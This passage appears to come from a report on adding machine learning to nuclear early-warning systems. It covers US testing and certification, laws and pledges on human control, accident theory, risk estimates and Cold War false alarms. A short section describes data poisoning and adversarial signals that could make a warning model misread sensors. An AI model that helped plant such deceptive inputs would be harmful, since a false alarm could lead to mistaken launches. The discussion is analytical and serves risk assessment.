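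A machine-learning model provides no such list, and retraining it to recognise a new missile can change how it responds to sunlight it used to ignore. Horowitz suggests that people could stop worrying about an algorithm if it were as reliable and explainable as a calculator, but he thinks this is unlikely. Systems that follow written rules can also fail, and he notes that the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did not involve machine learning.

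No one can trace the American system as a whole either. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, but that he could not "effectively explain" why. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes 2026) quotes him as saying that engineers had built the system fifty years earlier along many different paths. Hyten's confidence came from the system's record. A commander in his position has equally good reason to leave working parts alone and to worry when their age forces him to replace them.

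Officials also credit a culture of safety. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, says that false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War are much harder to imagine today, though not impossible. His examples are safer explosives in warheads and missiles that no longer burn liquid fuel. These are real improvements in preventing accidents with weapons, but they provide no evidence about mistakes in warning.

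### From requirement to daily use

The process for fielding a new American warning system varies with the system's size and who pays for it, but it usually begins with requirements. The military service that wants the system writes down what it must do, and senior officials approve the document. For nuclear command and control, the head of Strategic Command has the leading role, though Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations. The evidence at this stage is mostly analysis of new threats and of what existing sensors miss.

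A good requirement for warning software would set a minimum detection rate, a maximum rate of false alarms and a time limit, all in terms that a tester can check. Officials can stop the project at this stage by refusing to approve or fund it, but they can also leave one of these limits out of the requirement. According to Peck, the Defense Innovation Unit's request set no limit on false alarms. Without one, a system cannot fail a test for producing too many.

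**Developmental testing** comes next. The programme manager runs it, and the contractor does much of the work. Engineers run recorded sensor data and simulated attacks through the software and check the results against the specification, which is called verification. Software that fails goes back for repair, and the official who oversees the programme can withhold permission to continue. These tests find many faults, but the people running them have deadlines and want the programme to succeed.

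Congress requires **independent operational testing** of major programmes. Ordinary crews, rather than engineers, use the system in conditions as close as possible to real service. Each service has a test organisation separate from the office that buys the equipment. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this testing, approves the test plans for major programmes, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the system works. A major weapons programme normally cannot enter full production until these tests are complete.

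The director can delay a programme and embarrass its managers, but cannot veto it. The rule about production also suits aircraft better than software, which has no production line and may reach users in a series of small updates. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the director to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work "against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimise failures. This would address Singer's worry about enemies who manipulate the data, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

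A system for nuclear use then needs **certification for nuclear command and control**. Because the governing directives are secret, outsiders do not know exactly who grants it or what evidence they require. The Air Force's practice for weapons gives some idea of the process. Specialists independent of the developer analyse the critical software for any way it could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. A learned model would be hard to analyse in this way, so certification may be the strongest barrier to machine learning in the warning system itself. It is less protection against software outside that system, such as a missile-defence tool whose confidence scores also reach warning officers.

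**Crew exercises** test the people along with the machine. Instructors present simulated attacks and false reports, and evaluators check whether the crew reaches the right assessment in time. A commander can take a crew that fails off duty until it has retrained. Horowitz wants this training to cover automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Instructors could test for this bias by giving the crew a wrong assessment labeled high-confidence. If many crews accepted it, the fault would lie with the design, and the commander would have grounds to withdraw the tool.

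**Monitoring in service** lasts as long as the system operates. Its users record failures, look for trends and decide whether the system still meets its standard. They can order repairs, restrict its use or go back to an older method. The Senate committee's draft would add a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous and AI systems.

### What Strategic Command measures

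The most detailed public evidence of such monitoring is SI 526-01, a Strategic Command instruction from June 2020 that the Nautilus Institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The instruction covers weapons and the orders to fire them, although Hayes at one point misleadingly gives it a title about missile warning. It applies to units that validate and report the capabilities of nuclear weapon systems, and its three databases are for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and gravity bombs. Nothing in his account suggests that it covers the satellites, radars or warning centres.

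It therefore provides no direct evidence about warning, but it shows how Strategic Command tests something it considers vital. The two main quantities the services must estimate for each weapon are the probability that the warhead will detonate at its target if the enemy does not interfere, and accuracy, which they express as the radius within which half the warheads should land. Tests of a new weapon establish both figures to a required precision. Annual tests then check whether either has worsened by more than a set amount. The databases must include the reasons for each failure and enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

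The services test the chain of command too. If feasible, every flight test begins with a practice launch order. The services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step in time, including decoding and authenticating the order and unlocking the weapon. Twice a year, missile crews turn their keys in a simulated launch while the missile stays in its silo. Strategic Command also grades the radio links between its airborne command post and the silos on their performance over the previous 12 months. A link that works 99 per cent of the time is graded green, and one below 96 per cent is graded red.

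These are serious standards. If Strategic Command monitored warning software in the same way, a decline in a model's performance would probably be noticed before long. The services can apply for a waiver when they cannot run enough tests, but they must state the risk and explain how they will reduce it.

Hayes is much less impressed. His main criticism concerns how planners combine the measurements. They calculate the probability that a weapon arrives at its target as

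P(arrival) = P(survives until launch) × P(works) × P(penetrates defences) × P(clears the terrain)

The planners' formula leaves out the crew's reliability. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90 per cent of the time and a crew that receives and carries out its order 85 per cent of the time. The chance that both succeed is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, but the formula would use 90 per cent. He fears that such figures could make a president too confident of controlling a nuclear war.

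The formula's starting point matters more for early warning, because it assumes that a valid order exists and leaves out whether anyone should have given it. The measurements that Hayes describes are mostly about "always". An organisation with the same habits could know very precisely how often its warning software detects a missile and how often its links are working, but only roughly how often the software would raise a false alarm in a crisis. This is only a suspicion, because the ten measures that censors removed from the 2011 warning instruction may well include false reports.

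The instruction also has no measures designed for machine learning. Hayes proposes adding error rates of both kinds, resistance to deceptive inputs and the time people need to work with the software. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

### Laws and pledges on human control

Testing would matter less if the law already kept automation out of early warning. The broadest American promise, which General Cotton repeated to Congress in 2025, is to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. It dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. Chris McGuire, who suggested such a pledge while at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd at the time. Britain and France later adopted versions of the pledge.

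The word "informing" should cover warning, but McGuire wants the restriction to apply only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls a general ban on AI in nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning.

Congress took a similar view in the 2025 defence authorisation act. The policy statement that Hays quotes from the act does not mention early warning, but *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* also states that AI offers opportunities to "strengthen the security of" early warning networks. This may mean only protecting them from hackers. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to draft the section, reads it more broadly, writing in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in "early warning capabilities".

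Singer overstates the section by listing it among laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. Congress stated a policy and asked for particular care to keep AI from exposing strategic assets to new risks, but it set no standard for warning software and no penalty for ignoring the policy.

The next year's act seems to have added nothing on this. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the nuclear provisions, lists none on AI or early warning. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 goes further and would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, and the Arms Control Association reports no ban on AI in warning. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released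 a full text of the bill, which negotiators had drawn from the Senate committee's and the House's versions. The launch ban is best treated as a proposal until an act with that wording becomes law.

The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 does not cover early warning either, and Vaddi would not call it an agreement. He considers it a success that the two governments published the same sentence after the meeting, and he says that people outside government are now trying to work out how to put the commitment into practice.

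President Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report the account that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on his return. His words, as quoted by Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, were that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

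"Any military decisions" could include an officer's judgement that an attack is under way. But Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would not include a warning. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is too vague to restrict a warning system. The United States therefore has only one executive promise that probably covers warning systems, and it relies on testing for most of its protection against a bad system.

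### Testing in Russia and China

Nearly everything known about that testing concerns the American military. Russia and China have published no comparable account of who tests their warning software, what standard it must meet or who could reject it. They may test it thoroughly, but the American process depends partly on a test office that reports to Congress, and neither Russia nor China has a legislature with much power to act on a critical report.

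Horowitz's own theory gives reasons to expect other countries to take more risks than the United States. He thinks American caution may come from confidence that the country could retaliate after a first strike. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted by automation because their forces are more vulnerable. He also suggests that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may prefer machines that cannot disobey.

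Russia provides some evidence for this. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment, or whether it exists. Horowitz argues that most states will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons that reduce their control, but he calls Russia "a large caveat".

Singer's evidence suggests that China's leadership wants to direct military operations from Beijing and wants machines that follow its orders, which makes automated launch less likely. But this evidence does not show how well Chinese engineers test the software that would alert those leaders to an attack. Good American testing cannot make up for weak testing in China, because a false alarm in any one country that launches on warning could start a war.

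## The argument that accidents would follow despite testing

Even thorough testing of a military's warning software might not prevent an accident, because testers examine individual parts and the combinations of faults they have thought of. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents in certain systems come from combinations nobody thought of, and that extra alarms and safeguards can make this worse by adding complexity.

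### Normal accidents

Perrow worked out the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry summarising the theory, attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

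Perrow thought a system was prone to such accidents if it was both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators cannot foresee, often because the parts share a component or because operators can read the system's state only indirectly. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, and nobody can pause them or substitute another method. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take a sick teacher's class the next week. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow put military early warning in the same corner of his chart of industries. He called the resulting accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even though they may be very rare.

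Early warning fits this description fairly well. Missile flight times limit how long anyone can spend investigating an odd reading. The wider command system has about 250 components, which allow about 31,000 pairs of simultaneous faults, 2.6 million sets of three and 159 million sets of four. The accident at Three Mile Island took a set of four. Most of these combinations would be harmless, and engineers can rule out many of them in groups, but no test programme can try them all.

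Automation could move a warning system in either direction on both of Perrow's scales. A fusion model connects sensors that used to report separately, so a fault in one can change how the model processes data from the others. Participants at a February 2026 meeting, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought that using AI to combine early-warning data might raise the risk of accidental error. A similar group had classed early warning as a low-stakes use a year earlier, but it was considering rule-based software. Faster software tightens the coupling if commanders use the time saved to decide sooner, and loosens it if they use that time to check the warning.

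Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, but complex systems need people near the fault to use their own judgement, because only they can see what is odd about it. Early warning needs both at once. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to pass on his computer's report of an American attack. Tegmark (2015) points out in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that a computer in his place would have followed protocol.

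### Sagan and the nuclear forces

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear forces. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched formerly classified archives and found close calls unknown to the public. In *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference talk on the same research, he gives three reasons for them. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, so one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards (a common-cause failure). Tight coupling then spreads the failure quickly. People inside the organisation also have their own interests, which limit what it learns from near-accidents.

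One of his cases is the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber, carrying hydrogen bombs, near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there as a backup, so its crew could report whether a sudden silence from the radar meant an attack. If the aircraft had hit the radar, the main system and its backup would have gone silent together.

Sagan's point about interests is the most direct answer to Horowitz, who expects militaries to reject unsafe systems because they want systems that work. A military contains many organisations with different interests. The programme office wants its software in service, the command wants to keep its mission, and an officer who reports a near miss may be reporting a failure by his own unit. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found that these interests made training ineffective, that units often failed to learn from accidents, and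 that some lessons they did draw could do harm.

### The reply from high-reliability theory

Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few accidents, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's pessimism. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on aircraft carriers, which came closer to the "edge of the envelope" than any other operation their group had studied. Related studies covered air traffic control and power grids. The researchers found that such organisations give safety a high priority, keep their technical expertise, pay close attention to small problems and learn from them. Front-line staff may also set aside a foolish rule in an emergency, roughly as Petrov did.

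The nuclear record gives this view some support. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has led to a launch. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the near misses Sagan describes could be evidence of either luck or effective defences, and that neither normal accident theory nor high reliability theory offers a systematic way to tell which.

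They find other faults in both camps. Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely, and he conceded that he might have partly inferred them from how often accidents happened, which would make the theory circular. He put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems he considered dangerous, but they rarely crash, while mining falls outside that group and has a long history of accidents.

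Their objection to the high-reliability researchers matters more for early warning. They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake, and work in sectors that barely affect each other. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay an aircraft or send it elsewhere. Staff in a warning centre cannot delay or divert an incoming missile, so good habits may achieve less there than on a flight deck.

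The crews also get different practice. A deck crew launches and recovers real aircraft every day at sea and sees its mistakes at once. Warning crews often practice dismissing harmless events, but they have never seen a real attack. If software filters out most harmless events, they will get less practice at dismissing them.

Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. In nuclear early warning, the hazard is a launch based on sensor data alone. By their reasoning, a state would gain more from giving up launch on warning than from adding another sensor.

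### From the first fault to the decision

A false alarm would have to pass through several steps to end in war. Software reports a launch, a crew confers, a second kind of sensor confirms the attack or at least fails to rule it out, a commander expresses confidence in the warning, and a leader decides to retaliate. Accidents could start in very different ways, and automation would affect each differently.

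A natural event, such as sunlight or an unusual echo, can produce a signal strong enough to pass the threshold, and the software labels it a missile. In 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive, and reflected sunlight later caused a false alarm in a satellite system, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. When the software reports a missile, the crew looks for the same object on another sensor. If that sensor has no view of the area, the doubtful report can still reach the commander.

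Automation could stop this chain of events at its start. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. But automation also adds a new source of error, because the model may assign high confidence to a wrong label and the crew cannot trace why.

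Warning centres need simulated attacks to train crews and test equipment. If a simulation enters the live system without a label marking it as simulated, every display that draws on that system shows the same attack, so the displays seem to confirm each other. A crew can discover the error by calling the sensor sites, where the screens will show nothing unusual.

Machine learning adds opportunities to mistake a simulated attack for a real one, because developers need simulated attacks to train, test and retrain a model. Software could also keep simulated data out of the live system by rejecting any data without proof of origin. That would help only if the exercise system and the live system did not share the fault that let the simulation through.

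A component fault, such as a failing chip or damaged cable, can put false numbers into a message. The computers treat these as missiles, and the crew has to work out whether the sensors detected anything. A simple display may show the numbers jumping about in a way no real attack would, which makes people suspicious. A model trained to make sense of noisy data might turn the same numbers into a plausible attack. But Agahi suggests that AI could also spot a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings, which would stop the false alarm before any conference. The monitoring software would need its own data and power supply, or the fault that caused the alarm could disable the monitor as well.

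Rule-based software fails when it meets a missile or sky that no rule covers, and machine learning fails when the case lies outside its training data. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller 2021) calls this "brittle failure". Suppose a country launches a new type of research rocket. A classifier with no category for it picks the nearest one, perhaps a submarine-launched missile. Other software then estimates a target from that label, and the crew receives a complete and consistent account of an attack.

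Automation would remove some of these failures, because a well-trained model handles many more conditions than a set of written rules, but it could also introduce new ones. Developers have too few real examples of newer or less tested missiles to train the model on, and Hruby and Miller expect them to fill the gaps with simulations of how rockets burn. Errors in those simulations could then cause the model to make mistakes in detecting real missiles.

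**Deliberate deception.** An enemy can plant misleading examples in a model's training data (data poisoning) or present the sensors with a signal that the model will misread. Researchers have made image classifiers fail with changes too small for a person to notice. Decoys can fool rule-based systems too, but poisoning is a new risk, and Hruby and Miller warn that it often stays hidden until the model makes a mistake. The false report then goes through the usual conferences, where it may be more convincing than an accidental one because an enemy designed it to be believed.

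A nuclear state would seldom want to fake an attack on its rival, since the rival might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack. A terrorist group that hoped to set two enemies against each other would be more likely to fake an attack.

Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how a false alarm can lead two countries to escalate in response to each other. The first country raises its readiness while it checks the alarm. The second notices and takes precautions of its own. The first detects these, takes them as confirmation of the alarm, and goes further. This continues until one side's leader has to decide whether to fire.

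Automation speeds up this chain because each side detects and answers the other's moves sooner. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 meeting argued that slow responses through human channels help to calm a crisis. Automation could also add a link to the chain, since assessment software may count the rival's troop movements as independent evidence of an attack when the first alarm caused them. Suspicion could have a similar effect without any software fault. Participants in an earlier workshop, summarised in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), worried that a state might wrongly believe its rival had connected early warning to automated launch.

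The software could miss a real attack by discarding a faint signal or classifying a launch as harmless. People confer to check an alarm, but a missed attack would not trigger one. The first certain evidence may come from a radar minutes later, or from an explosion, leaving leaders less time to decide and perhaps damaged communications. A better detector would catch more of these launches and restore the lost minutes. If developers adjusted a detector mainly to avoid false alarms, it could miss more launches without any sign that a person could notice.

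The fear of missing an attack also makes false alarms more dangerous. Leaders who doubt that their system will detect an attack in time may lower the alarm threshold or accept weaker evidence.

### What a crisis and a deadline change

In calm times a president has little reason to believe that a surprise attack is under way, so most of these chains of events would end with the president, if not earlier. During a confrontation between nuclear powers, an attack becomes plausible, and the standard of evidence may also fall.

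*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites an account of NORAD's Cold War practice by Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely. A false reading from either satellites or radars could then produce a high-confidence assessment, despite the requirement for two sources.

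NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to treat one as a sign of attack. A broken link that would normally just be repaired could then help convince a commander that war had begun. Outsiders do not know how much of this practice survives.

Launch on warning makes leaders decide while they are still unsure whether the attack is real. Tegmark notes that missiles from submarines could destroy most silos within 7 to 13 minutes of launch. In the invented example used earlier, warning takes 8 minutes and launching takes 7. Together they take two minutes longer than even a 13-minute flight, which leaves the president no time to decide. A government that still wants to launch in time must detect faster, accept less evidence or settle part of the decision in advance.

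### An attempt to estimate the risk

Barrett and colleagues put these dangers into a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back through everything that would have to go wrong. Where several things must all happen, the chances multiply. Where any one of several chains would be enough, their rates add up:

annual rate of mistaken launches = x₁ × p₁₁ × p₁₂ × … + x₂ × p₂₁ × p₂₂ × … + …

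Each x is the yearly number of alarms of one kind, and each p is the chance that one barrier against that kind fails. There are three kinds: alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference, lesser alarms that a crew fails to clear up in time during a crisis, and acts of nuclear terrorism that look like an attack by the other country.

The share of alarms still unresolved when leaders must decide depends heavily on how long they have. If crews need an average of y minutes to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, that share is e^(−w/y). With y at 3.5 minutes, the value that Barrett and colleagues thought most likely, about 1.4 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved after 15 minutes, and about 42 per cent after 3 minutes.

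The calculation was run 10,000 times, with each uncertain input drawn from a range. The results are annual probabilities that the United States or Russia launches because of a mistaken warning.

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

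The range runs from one mistaken launch in 5,000 years to one in 14 years in the first case, and from one in 100,000 years to one in 20 years in the second. Even these wide ranges depend heavily on judgement.

The alarm rates are the best-supported inputs because they come from American counts for 1977 to 1983. Each year in that period, NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences about possible threats and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's rates were the same and that neither country's rates had changed much in thirty years. They had little choice, since NORAD stopped publishing its figures in the mid-1980s.

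They judged the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis to be between zero and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, which amounts to counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in fifty years. They had no case of a false alarm reaching a leader during a crisis, so they treated every chance of launch from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. For calm times they had one case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that led Russia's president to consider a response and decide against it. From this they derived a chance of launch that averages one in three. If a reader thinks one in 100 is more realistic, the calm-time part of the estimate becomes about thirty times smaller.

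Barrett and colleagues say that some of the model's inputs are probably too high, but that it also leaves out many ways things could go wrong. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of getting through the 37 years they considered without a mistaken launch, so the absence of a nuclear war does not settle whether the risk was that high.

One of their results bears on automation. Reducing the number of false alarms lowered the estimated risk by less than one might expect, because they estimated the chance that a threat assessment conference would go on to involve the president from the number of conferences that had not. After 30 harmless conferences, the method gives an average chance of 1 in 32, but after only three it gives 1 in 5. A system that raises fewer alarms therefore leaves less evidence that its alarms are harmless. The higher estimate reflects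 this lack of data and is not evidence that crews handle rare alarms badly.

The other result supports the case for faster warning. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year. Software that gave leaders more usable time could help in a similar way.

Barrett returned to the subject in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND and found no sign that the United States consistently used a method to assess this risk.

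### Fewer alarms and more risk

An illustrative calculation shows how better detection could go together with greater danger. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.1 (one in ten years) | 0.01 (one in a hundred years) |
| Chance that an alarm comes in a crisis | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that it passes the human and sensor checks | 1% | 20% |
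| Chance that leaders then launch | 10% | 10% |
| Mistaken launches per year | 5 in a million | 10 in a million (1 in 100,000) |

The new system is ten times better by the measure that a tester would probably report, yet the risk of war has doubled because the checks now fail twenty times as often. If the checks had stayed as reliable as before, the risk would have fallen tenfold, to 1 in 2 million a year.

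Part of a rise from 1 per cent to 20 in the share of serious false alarms that get past the checks could happen without any added danger. At 1 per cent, 10 of every 1,000 such alarms get past. Good software might remove 900 that people would have dismissed anyway, leaving 100 that include the same 10 convincing ones. The share that gets past would then be 10 per cent, but the danger would be unchanged. To reach 20 per cent, automation would have to weaken the checks or create new kinds of convincing false alarms.

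Automation could weaken the checks that catch false alarms. Officers who have seen the software be right for years may stop questioning it. A single fused score may conceal that only one sensor detected anything, and an unfamiliar rocket may fool both the software and the crew. For the critics to be right, at least one of these must happen and add more risk than a good detector would remove by preventing dangerous alarms. The checks must also fail during a crisis, when Barrett and colleagues expect evidence of an attack to be questioned least.

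### Four questions that divide the three positions

People who favor automation, people who trust military testing and people who expect accidents could all accept the arithmetic in this example. They disagree about which numbers to use, and those numbers depend on the answers to four questions.

1. **What do past false alarms show?** None led to a launch, which may mean that the safeguards were strong or that the alarms came at lucky moments. It also matters how often machines caused the trouble and how often people stopped it, because automation would change the balance between them.

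2. **Can tests prove a system for an attack that nobody has seen?** Horowitz's case for military caution depends on testers being able to recognise an unsafe system. If their simulations leave out the conditions that would fool it, a careful military could approve it in good faith.

3. **Do people and second sensors catch a machine's errors?** Advocates can tolerate an imperfect detector if officers and radars stop most of its mistakes. Perrow and Sagan would expect some faults to get past several checks at once.

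4. **Do testing standards survive pressure?** A military may reject unsafe software in peacetime and accept it when a rival seems to be ahead or an old system is about to fail. Sagan's work suggests looking at what organisations do when safety conflicts with their other goals, as well as at the rules they write.

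## What caused past false alarms, and what stopped them

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. Hart and Goldwater separately counted 3,703 routine conferences over the same period, with 1,544 in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980.

The senators' figures for routine conferences cover only those prompted by sensor data. NORAD officers told the senators that computers and communications equipment also sent out false information, perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of it before June 1980.

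Two of the four threat assessment conferences that the senators listed began with sensor readings. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, but it was unclear where that one was going.

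The other alarm that began with a sensor is harder to explain. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile at the waters off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. He found it "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still unknown and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely. The senators' 1980 report nevertheless attributes the alarm to a falling rocket body. Investigators may have learned more in the meantime, but the official explanation may also be less certain than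 the report suggests.

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, followed false warnings that came from NORAD's own computer system. These are the best documented of the famous false alarms.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland, which had just gone on duty, picked up echoes from the rising moon. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to come back, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to one of these later pulses will place the object a few thousand kilometres away instead of nearly 400,000.

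Popular accounts disagree about what NORAD saw. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the radar had found "dozens" of missiles, while Commonplace Facts (2025) reports nearly a thousand. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a formerly secret official history, mentions only a report of a missile attack that people quickly understood to be false, and gives no number of missiles or minutes.

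The alarm, set off by radar echoes from the moon, reached NORAD's headquarters. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, called it off because the Soviet Union would hardly attack the United States while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the United Nations. The radar had also failed to predict where any of the missiles would land. The lasting fix was to have software discount the moon's echoes, which is possible because astronomers can predict the moon's position exactly.

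### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, simulated data appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive calls this explanation a distortion, because the data came from software being used to test NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

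*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on a memorandum to Carter in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm. The display in Colorado showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and the computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A later release by the National Security Archive puts the number on the screens at 1,400. The operators could not tell at first sight that the attack was false, because engineers had designed the scenario to resemble a real attack.

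Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. Some satellites and radars sent them data directly as well as through NORAD, and those sensors were working normally and showed no missiles. Brown wrote that the conference identified the alarm as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Both may be right if the officers on the call reached their conclusion before NORAD made its formal assessment.

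Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had far better access to the facts, but he also wanted to be reassuring. The diplomats who briefed NATO allies wanted to reassure them too. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1979), they said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan later found that this alert had never happened.

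Brown first banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Air Force then set up a separate test centre for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but its superiors had turned it down for lack of money.

The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm is probably about the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates attributes the alarm to an exercise tape, and an article by the head of the Arms Control Association, as reprinted in Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings &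 the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dates the call to November 1979. The Association's own copy of the article, Kimball (2019), dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and Odom is on record as having listened to the conference that night. Whichever date is right, Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory years later, so his account is weak evidence of how close Brzezinski came to calling Carter.

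### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began to fail, and random zeros turned into twos.

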